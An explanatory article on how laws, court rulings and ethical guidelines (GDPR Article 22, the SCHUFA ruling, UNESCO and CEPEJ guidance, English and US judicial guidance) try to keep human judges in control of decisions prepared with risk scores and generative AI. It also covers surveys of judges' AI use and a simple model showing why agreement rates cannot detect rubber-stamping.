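# Human oversight of AI in judicial decision-making

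## Judicial discretion and the AI tools now used in courts

Human oversight of AI in judicial decision-making means the rules and habits that keep a judge in charge of a decision that software helped prepare. The software may have estimated how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, searched the case law, summarized a long file or drafted the ruling. Lawmakers, courts and international bodies have mostly responded by requiring that a human judge still make the decision. How much judges must do to meet this requirement depends on what deciding a case involves and on what the software gives them.

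### What a judge does in deciding a case

A bail hearing is a small example of a judge's work. Suppose the police have arrested a 22-year-old man for burglary. He has one earlier conviction and once failed to turn up at court. The judge must decide whether he waits for his trial in jail or at home. She first finds the relevant facts, such as whether he missed the earlier date because he was running away or because the summons went to an old address. She then interprets the law, including what the bail statute means by a "substantial risk" of absconding, and applies it to those facts. This often leaves her more than one lawful option. She may be able to release him on his promise to return, order him to report to the police every week, require money as security, or detain him. She has to choose and give her reasons.

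Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, defines judicial discretion as the power to choose between alternatives that are all lawful (Bendor and Segal, 2011, *The Judicial Discretion of Justice Aharon Barak*). The definition presumes that the judge thinks, researches and weighs the options instead of choosing mechanically. A judge who steps outside the lawful range makes an error that an appeal court can correct, and a legislature can narrow the range almost to nothing, as it does with mandatory minimum sentences. Within the range, two conscientious judges may treat the same person differently without either breaking the law.

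Part of the bail decision is a prediction, which is the part software can most obviously supply. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write a tool's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded information such as age, charges and criminal history. They write a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for details of the case that are missing from the data, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise from striking but uninformative cues, such as a defendant's manner, and from the judge's own fatigue. In the burglary case, the story about the old address belongs to U and the man's slouch in the dock probably belongs to ε. A judge cannot easily tell which of her impressions belong to U and which to ε, so evidence is needed to establish whether she improves on the tool's prediction.

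Even a perfect prediction would not determine what a judge should decide. Judges may also weigh considerations that are not predictions, such as retribution in sentencing. And a judge who knows that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing his trial must still decide whether that risk justifies detaining him until then.

### Risk scores

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The two most discussed instruments are American: the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial, and COMPAS, a commercial product from Equivant. Most such tools are AI only in a loose sense. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most of those in use rest on older statistical methods instead of machine learning. The PSA combines nine weighted factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard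 technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Equivant discloses little about COMPAS, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Judges usually see a risk category rather than the model's raw output, which is a probability. Someone has to decide whether a probability of, say, 35% counts as high risk. Lowering the threshold labels more people as dangerous who would have caused no trouble, while raising it misses more of those who would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative rather than empirical. A judge who treats "high risk" as a fact about the defendant therefore also accepts someone else's view of how much risk is too much.

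The scores have predictive value, which researchers commonly measure by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend or abscond than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools would put roughly three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), by the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 finding that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to misclassify Black defendants as higher risk. Risk instruments do not take race as an input, but they typically include age, which correlates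 with race in American criminal data.

Courts also use predictive software to sort cases. Brazil's Supreme Court uses VICTOR to help identify appeals that meet the requirement of "general repercussion", meaning importance beyond the parties themselves. The task takes a person 44 minutes on average and takes VICTOR a couple of seconds. Sabra observes in *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* that VICTOR arguably determines which cases are admissible.

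### Generative AI

Generative AI produces new text or other content in response to a request. The most important kind in courts is the large language model, which builds its answer piece by piece from patterns in its training text. Judges encounter these models in general chatbots such as ChatGPT and in legal research services such as Westlaw. The models write answers to legal questions, summaries of evidence, chronologies and draft orders.

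It is harder for a judge to stay critical of a summary than of a score, because a score is visibly an outside opinion and a good summary reads like the file itself. If a summary of the burglary file records the missed court date but omits the letter about the old address, the judge may never learn that there was anything to weigh. Satterthwaite cites this as one reason it is extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist from tools that can interfere in decisions. Even software that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning.

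Some systems also draft legal reasoning. In June 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court in China introduced a language model, trained on two trillion characters of legal text, for civil and commercial cases. According to Sabra, the system summarises the facts and disputed issues, generates prompts to guide the judge through the hearing, and writes reasoning to support the judge's preliminary decision. The judge then reviews and refines the text. In principle, the judge reaches a preliminary decision before the system generates the reasoning for it. Argentina's Prometea also drafts legal opinions, but it predicts outcomes from precedents as well, so users can see a suggested result before they have made their own decision.

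The best-known fault of generative AI is hallucination, or plausible but false output, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes an American judge whose law clerk had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for one on the same question. The tool's memo cited 11 cases, of which 10 were fake. Tools with access to a legal database make fewer such errors, though it is harder to stop them from misstating what a real case decided. Satterthwaite cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others in which research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those rates are for the versions then on sale and are a poor guide to current ones.

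A judge can look up a false citation, but two other problems come from how the judge responds to the tool's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a judge reads "high risk" and orders detention without asking about the missed court date. Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgment. A judge who would otherwise have imposed 18 months in prison might read a draft that proposes 36, reject it as too harsh and impose 24. The draft affected her sentence even though she checked it and disagreed with it. More careful checking is an obvious remedy for automation bias, but it may do little about anchoring.

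### How many judges use these tools

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. Jaitley and colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, drew a random sample of 502 judges across four types of court from a list of 1,738 active federal judges and sent them a short questionnaire in December 2025. It asked about six named general chatbots and six named legal tools. Of the 112 judges who replied, just over 60% had used at least one in their judicial work, 22.4% did so daily or weekly, and 38.4% never had. Daniel Linna, one of the study's leaders, believes it is the first survey of federal judges' AI use to use a random sample, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

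It is as defensible to say that about half of the surveyed judges use AI as to say that about 60% do. When asked later what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", although fifteen of them had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. They may have forgotten, or they may not have counted an occasional search as "using AI".

Most of the reported use stays some distance from the ruling itself:

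| Task | Share of judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Of the 110 judges who answered this question, two (1.8%) chose "Make decisions." This was one option in a list, so their answers don't show what they meant by it.

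AI can also enter a judge's work through law clerks, who do much of the reading and drafting in American judges' offices. Of the judges surveyed, 39.8% reported that their staff used AI for legal research, and several admitted that they did not know what their staff did. Jaitley and colleagues think that judges are more likely to under-report such use than to exaggerate it. A clerk's memo to a judge can therefore contain unlabeled AI output. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in their offices, and about a quarter had no official policy. Nearly half said that their court administration had offered no training.

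LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for random sampling error, not for possible differences between the judges who answered and the 390 who did not. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support any conclusion about their courts.

An earlier survey by UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, is now mainly of historical interest. UNESCO's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024) says the survey ran from September 2023 to April 2024 and drew answers from over 500 people in 96 countries. In its draft guidelines for courts, UNESCO (2024) reported that 44% of these "judicial operators" had used AI tools for work, while 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. The term includes prosecutors and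 lawyers as well as judges, so the American figures cannot be treated as a continuation of the same trend. For example, Sabra reports that 28% of respondents used AI for drafting, but a lawyer drafting documents for one side of a case is doing different work from a judge drafting the judgment.

Both surveys asked individuals about their own use, which can far exceed what courts have officially adopted. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Executive summary* of its report on AI in courts describes official use in the Australian state of Victoria as early-stage, with the first pilots under way.

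### Why the law assigns the decision to a judge

The rule that a judge must decide is much older than these tools. One of its several legal roots is judicial independence. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, guarantees a fair and public hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The UN's principles on the judiciary require judges to decide without improper influence "from any quarter". The concern with AI is that a government or company that designs a court's software may gain such influence without ever speaking to a judge. Satterthwaite interprets the right to an independent tribunal as requiring access to a human judge, but the treaty does not use the word "human" to describe the tribunal, and her reports do not bind states.

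Another basis is the right to be heard by the person who decides. The US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear." The case concerned a government minister who had fixed prices, but the same principle applies to judges. The Court accepted that subordinates might sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the official who made the decision considered it. In the bail example, the man is entitled to explain the old address to someone whose mind the explanation could still change.

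Judges must also give reasons, so that the losing side can see why it lost and an appeal court can check the reasoning. This is difficult when nobody in the courtroom can explain how a tool reached its result. UNESCO's training material for judges, as Satterthwaite summarises it, also warns that judges may start to write reasons that justify departing from the software's answer instead of reasons that explain their own.

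Finally, the law gives the power to decide to the judge, who may not delegate it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes the Canadian version of this rule, which bars judges from handing their decisions to a clerk, an assistant or a piece of software, however capable. The rule allows help from a person or a program, and it has never stopped clerks from researching points of law and drafting opinions for judges. The hard legal question is how much help a judge can accept before she has delegated the decision itself.

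## What separates meaningful oversight from a rubber stamp

A judge who signs whatever the software produces has plainly delegated her decision. Lawyers call this a rubber stamp, meaning formal human approval of an AI output without independent consideration. The most developed legal test for distinguishing a rubber stamp from real oversight comes from data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. Legislators wrote most of those rules with banks, employers and public offices in mind, and they fit courts imperfectly.

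### The word "solely"

France's *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* is one of the oldest of these texts and the strictest with courts. Section 2 forbids courts to base a decision that appraises a person's conduct on automatic processing that describes the person's profile or personality. It forbids other decisions about conduct, public or private, only if they are based "solely" on such processing. On its plain wording, an official could use a profile as long as something else also went into the decision, but a court could not base its decision on one even if the judge had considered it carefully first.

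*Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which a committee of the French National Assembly adopted, preserved the distinction and restated both halves in modern terms. A ministerial answer of December 2019, reproduced in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), cites the ban as Article 47 of the amended Act and calls it the main guarantee against wholly algorithmic justice. The ban is strict but narrow. A reoffending score arguably evaluates personality, so a French judge would take a legal risk by basing detention on a "high risk" label. A case-law search falls outside the ban because it evaluates nobody's personality.

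The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 uses the weaker form for everyone. Article 22, in the wording the EU's Court of Justice applied in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

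Under joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities last revised in February 2018, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Spain's authority, the AEPD, quotes the key passage in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still "solely" automated, even though a person is involved. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A person who treats the output as a recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding meets this standard.

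The guidelines leave much open, and according to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), reports that court rulings and research have raised questions about how substantial human involvement is in administrative decisions that are supposedly only "partially automated".

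### When the score is already the decision

The guidelines concern the person at the end of the process, but a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) drew attention to the score at its start. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, arose after a lender received negative information from the agency and refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal the factors and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

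The Court held that Article 22 still covered SCHUFA, because producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the borrower, and the bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not have that information.

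A judge who receives a risk score is in much the same position as the bank in SCHUFA. If a court's judges detain nearly everyone whom a tool labels high risk, then by the reasoning in that ruling the label may already be the decision, and the hearing a formality. This is only an analogy, because the Court was dealing with private credit, set no threshold for when a recipient draws "strongly" on a score, and did not consider a recipient who has a legal duty to hear the person concerned. In a commentary on the ruling, De Cooman counts two of these issues among the main controversies over Article 22: where the decision lies when profiling has several stages, and how human control affects whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing.

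The United Kingdom has since put the regulators' word "meaningful" into statute. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

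The new wording, fully in force since 5 February 2026, came with a looser rule. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without a human, provided they inform the person and offer a way to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. As LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out, human review therefore helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also a duty in its own right.

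Section 80 sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody ever uses it. Much of the argument about rubber stamps in court is about the difference between having an opportunity to intervene and using it, since a judge almost always has the opportunity to disagree.

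### How far these rules bind courts

The GDPR applies to courts. The law firm Wiggin reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed this in *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), a Dutch case about showing court documents to a journalist. But Article 55(3) bars data protection regulators from supervising courts "acting in their judicial capacity". Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The supervision of personal data in the courts* that this rule is meant to protect judicial independence. A recital of the GDPR, quoted by Daalder, a member of the Dutch Council of State, allows states to give the task to bodies within the judiciary instead. According to a CJEU research note, 24 national legal systems had passed or were preparing legislation to exclude the regulator.

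The authorities that wrote the "token gesture" test therefore cannot apply it to a judge's decisions. A party who suspects a rubber stamp has to complain to another judge or to any supervisory body the judiciary has set up. Criminal cases such as the burglary fall mainly under a related law, the Law Enforcement Directive, which has its own restriction on solely automated decisions and a similar exclusion for courts.

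Article 22 also does not guarantee anyone a human judge. A state can authorise solely automated decisions by law, but under SCHUFA that law must provide safeguards and respect the GDPR's general principles. France's ban expressly binds courts. Section 80 of the British Act does not mention courts, so its effect on judges depends on the rest of UK data protection law.

Even where it applies, a test based on whether a decision was "solely" automated is easy for judges to meet. A judge who holds a hearing, skims the file and signs her own order has usually done enough, even if she let the tool settle the only question in doubt.

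### The conditions, and how they fail in chambers

The AEPD breaks meaningful involvement down into things an organisation can check: authority, training, independence, and the means to do the job, including information and time. In a court, the list should also include the judge's duty to give reasons.

Authority is the power to change the result. In the AEPD's example, an inmate applies for parole, and his file contains an algorithm's prediction that he will reoffend. A prison officer cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement does not count as oversight. The judge does have that power, but earlier steps in the process can keep her from using it. A law clerk may do the only real check of an AI draft, or sorting software such as Brazil's VICTOR may influence which appeals go forward. The AEPD also asks whether the procedure lets the reviewer step in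 before the decision takes effect. If a judge reviews a detention order a week after it takes effect, she can release the man only after he has spent that week in detention.

The reviewer must also be competent in both the subject and the tool. For an automated diagnosis, the AEPD expects a health professional from the relevant specialty. A judge knows bail law, but she may not know that "high risk" can mean a 35% chance of missing trial. If she assumes it means 80%, she will defer to the label when she should question it.

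A reviewer also needs information. The AEPD's demanding list covers the data about the individual, how the organisation collected it, what the system left out and the system's limits. Trade secrecy can block access to much of this, as it did for the borrower in SCHUFA. The same problem arose in a later EU ruling about an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. Rödl's *France* describes how the Court had to balance the right to an explanation against the protection of commercial secrets. If an AI summary left out something like the letter about the old address, the reviewer would have to read the full file to find it, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

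Time is the easiest condition to quantify. The AEPD imagines a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or about 21 pages a minute. Similarly, a bail judge with 40 hearings in a five-hour session has seven and a half minutes for each, including the time the lawyers spend talking. If the court buys a risk tool and schedules 60 hearings in the same session, the judge has five minutes for each, and part of the efficiency gain comes from cutting the time for oversight.

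Even a judge with enough time may not consider the matter independently. The AEPD warns that an organisation's investment in a system can discourage staff from questioning it, and that people may suffer for disputing its results. A judge has a similar incentive to accept a high-risk label. If she releases a man the tool labelled high risk and he commits another burglary, reporters can find the label, whereas if she detains him, nobody will learn that he would have returned for trial.

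Automation bias can occur without such pressure. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace it to personal, motivational and organisational causes as well as to the design of the software. They therefore question whether Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does enough by requiring developers to help users stay aware of the bias. One possible safeguard is for the judge to write down a provisional view before opening the tool's recommendation, but this does little good if the facts behind that view came from an AI summary.

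A judge's written reasons are the main evidence that meaningful oversight took place. The European guidelines ask organisations to record how far a human took part and at what stage, and a judgment can serve as that record if it is specific. "I have considered the risk score together with all the circumstances" would fit any case. An explanation that the tool counted a missed hearing even though the summons went to an old address is more convincing. But specific reasons are now weaker evidence of deliberation, because a language model with access to the file can write them for whichever result the judge prefers.

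### Why the agreement rate is not enough

Court managers cannot observe what a judge considers, but they can measure her agreement rate, which is the share of AI outputs she leaves unchanged. A rate of 98% does not prove rubber-stamping, as a simple model of yes-or-no decisions shows.

Suppose that each case has one right answer and that the tool gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The judge corrects a share *d* of the tool's errors. She also wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct outputs. The errors left after her review are the tool's mistakes that she missed plus the new ones that she introduced:

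final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Human review lowers an AI system's error rate only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. This is equivalent to *e·d* > (1 − *e*)*·w*, where *e* is the error rate without review, *d* is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a tool that errs 10% of the time produces 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones. Judge A corrects 30% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct outputs. She fixes 30 errors but introduces 45 new ones, which leaves 115, more than the 100 the tool would have made alone. Judge B corrects 80% of the errors and overturns only 1% of the correct outputs. She fixes 80 errors and introduces 9, which leaves 29. Judge A overrides the tool 75 times and Judge B 89 times, so their agreement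 rates are almost the same even though their results are very different. The table adds three other hypothetical reviewers of the same tool.

| Reviewer | Tool's errors corrected (*d*) | Correct outputs overturned (*w*) | Final error | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Judge A | 30% | 5% | 11.5% | 92.5% |
| Judge B | 80% | 1% | 2.9% | 91.1% |
| Overrides 9% of cases by drawing lots | 9% | 9% | 17.2% | 91.0% |
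| Flawless judge | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

The reviewer who draws lots agrees with the tool about as often as Judge B does but makes roughly six times as many errors. The agreement rate also depends on how good the tool is. If the tool erred in 2% of cases, a flawless judge would agree with it 98% of the time, the same rate that seemed to prove rubber-stamping. A better tool also leaves fewer errors for the judge to correct. With a 2% error rate, a judge who overturns 5% of correct outputs ends up with 4.9% errors even if she catches every mistake the tool makes.

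The agreement rate alone therefore cannot identify a rubber stamp. This matters when applying SCHUFA to judges, because the finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases is close to an agreement rate. It was good evidence that the score largely settled the outcome, but it could not show whether anyone at the bank had thought about the application. To learn whether its judges' oversight works, a court would have to estimate *d* and *w* using cases whose answers it already knows. For example, it could plant false citations in test drafts, then count how many the judges catch and how many genuine citations they strike out.

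Much of a judge's work has no single correct answer, unlike checking whether a citation is real. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult or impossible to identify the true outcome an unbiased reviewer would have reached. If the law permits both detention and release with weekly reporting, a tool that favours one of them has not made an error that a judge could correct, and *e* and *d* lose their meaning. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although jailing a man who would have returned for trial is a different wrong from releasing one who absconds. Because it covers only yes-or-no decisions, it misses anchoring, such as when a draft proposing 36 months moves a sentence from 18 months to 24. It also counts only results. If nobody considered the young man's explanation about his old address, he did not get the hearing he was legally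 entitled to, even if the tool was right about his case.

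## What ethical guidelines ask of judges

In the EU, data protection authorities may not supervise how a judge decides a case. Judges receive most of their direct instructions about AI from non-binding guidelines on good practice, written by international bodies or the judiciary itself. The drafters agree, in nearly the same words, that AI may support a judge but not replace her. They agree much less on what this requires of a judge who has both a case file and an AI summary of it.

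### How guidance works without legal force

Ethical guidelines on AI create no offence and give the losing party no new ground of appeal. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) describes its own as "aspirational and advisory in nature". Their force comes from duties that judges already have, such as keeping confidences, deciding cases themselves and giving reasons, and they explain how those duties apply to AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to all the world. A judge who pastes in a confidential medical report breaches her existing duty of confidence, and if she has read the guidance, she can hardly claim that she did not know how chatbots work.

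Guidelines also address the people who run courts, and may have more effect on them than on judges. A chief justice cannot tell a judge how to decide a case without violating the judge's independence, but court leaders can choose which software to buy, block the rest and pay for training.

There is little evidence on whether guidance changes what judges do. Eleven Canadian courts told the magazine Canadian Lawyer that the Council's guidelines shape their judges' approach to generative AI, but this is self-reported. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July 2025, but in the December survey of federal judges that year, many still reported no office policy or no training.

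When something goes wrong, the pressure on judges to explain may come from outside the ethical guidelines. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) describes two American federal judges whose staff had used AI to draft orders that misidentified people and misquoted state law. In October 2025, replying to an inquiry by Senator Chuck Grassley, both judges said that the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review. In South Africa, the pressure came from an appeal. Bizcommunity's *Acting judge told to explain possible AI 'hallucinations' in judgment* reports that the appeal hearing turned up at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations in the acting judge's ruling.

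According to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, a strong majority of respondents to UNESCO's survey of people who work in courts saw a need for mandatory rules and guidance. UNESCO cannot impose rules on national courts, so it offers its guidelines as a reference for those who can, such as the drafters of India's proposed regulations.

### From "user control" to UNESCO's fifteen principles

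The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, set a model for later guidelines in 2018 with its ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. One of the charter's principles is that AI should remain "under user control". The phrase gives the judge authority over the tool but leaves unclear what she must do to control it.

UNESCO's Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals are meant to answer that question for the whole world. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, prepared the first draft, and UNESCO opened a later draft with 13 principles to public comment in 2024. UNESCO planned to publish the guidelines that November, but Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* gives the launch date as 4 December 2025 and the number of principles as 15.

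The draft's principle on human oversight requires little of courts. They should not rely "exclusively" on AI for decisions that may harm people's rights, and they should keep an "appropriate level" of human control. The word "exclusively" is close to "solely" in data protection law, and as easy to satisfy. Another recommendation in the draft is more demanding, because under it judges should use AI output only to complement legal analysis they have carried out with other methods and sources.

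UNESCO's final guidelines appear to be stricter than the draft. Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a law firm's summary for readers in Argentina, reports that courts should not delegate judicial functions or let automated systems have "decisive influence" over decisions. That standard resembles the one in SCHUFA. A judge who let an AI tool settle the only point in dispute would comply with the draft's wording but violate the final standard.

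Marval also reports a recommendation that judicial authorities periodically assess how their members use AI. The 2024 draft had asked courts to evaluate their AI systems. Such an evaluation can show that a system invents one citation in fifty, but a court has to study its judges to learn whether they catch the error. Legal Tech Monitor's *AI in the Courtroom* (2026) lists three risks to courts as institutions that UNESCO now highlights: control of judicial tools by profit-seeking private companies, subtle manipulation through biased output, and public or legislative pressure to adopt AI without proper safeguards. The draft had no such list.

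Much of the draft addresses institutions rather than judges. Under the draft, a court should assess how a decision-support tool would affect human rights before introducing it, and make the assessment available for public consultation. The court should require the supplier to agree to audits. It should also publish a register explaining who uses its AI systems and how, and update it at least once a year. If a system seems to cause harm, the court should suspend its use while investigating. The draft is less strict about human control, accepting "at least monitoring" where full supervision does not occur.

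Ethical guidelines ask individual judges to check generative AI output against reliable sources before using it in a legal document. Judges should also tell the parties which tool and version they used, and give them a chance to contest a decision that AI supported. Judges should report a tool they suspect is malfunctioning, and stop using a tool if they see that it may harm human rights.

Under the draft guidelines, judges who include AI-written text in a ruling should also put it in quotation marks and cite the tool. This works for a copied paragraph but works badly for an AI draft that the judge has rewritten sentence by sentence. It also cannot reveal anchoring, because a judge swayed by an AI draft may still write every word of the judgment herself.

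### The Council of Europe's rules on generative AI

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, adopted its own *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) in the same week as UNESCO's launch. The guidelines turn "user control" into specific rights for judges. AI output never binds judges, they may opt out of receiving suggestions, and nobody may require them to justify departing from one.

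The last of these rights matters most to a busy judge. The bail judge with seven and a half minutes for each hearing will find it much easier to agree with the tool if her court requires a written explanation for every override and each one takes five minutes. CEPEJ's rule spares her that work, but it also deprives the court of explanations that would help it find out whether its judges' overrides correct errors or introduce them. A court could collect explanations without favoring agreement by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the judge agreed with the tool.

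CEPEJ pairs these rights with duties. A judge should understand the limits of the AI tool she uses and thoroughly review every output before it is used in a decision. She should not delegate the decision, the legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence. CEPEJ wants training to instil a critical, "even dissenting" attitude and to guard against what it calls the bubble effect, in which a judge impressed by an efficient system stops consulting case-law databases and the underlying documents. It also says developers should not design systems to be as persuasive as possible.

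Courts should introduce generative AI in stages, starting with administrative work such as extracting names and dates. Routine orders, chronologies and the automatic recognition of disputed issues come next. Courts should wait for good results before letting AI assist with case-law research and, at the most advanced stage, propose drafts in highly standardised procedures. CEPEJ suggests pilots in small cases decided mainly on documents, such as payment orders and standardised fines. This caution roughly matches current practice. Of 33 states that answered a CEPEJ survey in October 2025, 46% reported using generative AI in their courts, mostly for summaries and editing. None mentioned using it to quantify the likely outcome of a case.

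The guidelines are less clear on cases involving loss of liberty, where a judge would most need clarity. In one paragraph, CEPEJ requires full human intervention in such cases and limits generative AI to "technical support functions". Under that rule, software could transcribe the burglary suspect's bail hearing but not suggest detaining him. Another paragraph requires understandable explanations for "AI-generated recommendations affecting liberty", which presupposes that courts may use such recommendations. It also calls for systems that promote alternatives to imprisonment. This aim may be humane, but it builds a preference about outcomes into a tool that is supposed to leave the choice to the judge.

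A similar tension exists between the right to opt out and CEPEJ's position that procedural law should settle in advance when courts use the system, so that judges need not activate it. The two rules are compatible if the system runs by default and a judge can switch it off. But a judge who leaves it on will receive suggestions she never asked for, possibly before she has thought about the case. CEPEJ also wants courts to use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Read literally, this would exclude the commercial language models that other paragraphs allow courts to buy under contract, since the explanation such a model writes is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

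### Drafting, checking and disclosure

National guidance has spread quickly. The Supreme Court of the Philippines adopted a framework in February 2026 (Manila Bulletin, *SC adopts framework on AI use in judiciary*, 2026), and Pakistan's judicial policy committee introduced guidelines in April (The Express Tribune, *Judicial top brass introduces guidelines for use of AI*, 2026). Both present AI as an aid to human judgment.

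England and Wales now have two texts on judicial use of AI. The October 2025 guidance is for judges and their staff. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, guides senior judges and officials on adopting AI, which is to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it after pilots that tested, among other things, how much human checking the tools' output needs. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that a steering group under the lead judge will examine new products and uses before they can proceed.

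The American interim guidance allows courts to use AI while they work on something more permanent, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. The training company AI CERTs summarizes the guidance as advice to avoid delegating decisions, verify outputs and consider disclosure. The table compares the American and English positions with the two international texts.

| Guidance | May AI draft the reasons? | Must the judge check the output? | Must the judge disclose AI use? |
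|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2024 draft | Yes, but AI may not issue binding decisions on its own | Yes, against reliable sources | Yes, marking the AI's text |
| CEPEJ, 2025 | It may propose drafts in highly standardised procedures, but judges may not delegate legal reasoning | Yes, thoroughly | Yes, including which elements AI assisted |
| England and Wales, 2025 and 2026 | AI may not displace judicial reasoning | Yes, and the judge must read the underlying documents | Generally no |
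| US federal courts, 2025 interim | Judges should avoid delegating decisions | Yes | Judges should consider it |

Ethical guidelines agree that judges must check AI output. In England, the responsible judge must ensure that every output is "reviewed, verified and approved", according to the position statement quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). A judge can, however, approve an output without reviewing or verifying it.

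The guidelines firmly prohibit some uses of AI in drafting, but the boundaries of those prohibitions are unclear. The English guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This reason applies to the chatbots of 2025 and will persuade fewer judges as the tools improve. The position statement has a more lasting basis, since according to Scottish Legal News it bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion, however good the AI may be. CEPEJ states the underlying argument explicitly when it discusses constitutional questions. It argues that even if AI became able to answer them, people should still decide, because the answers affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves.

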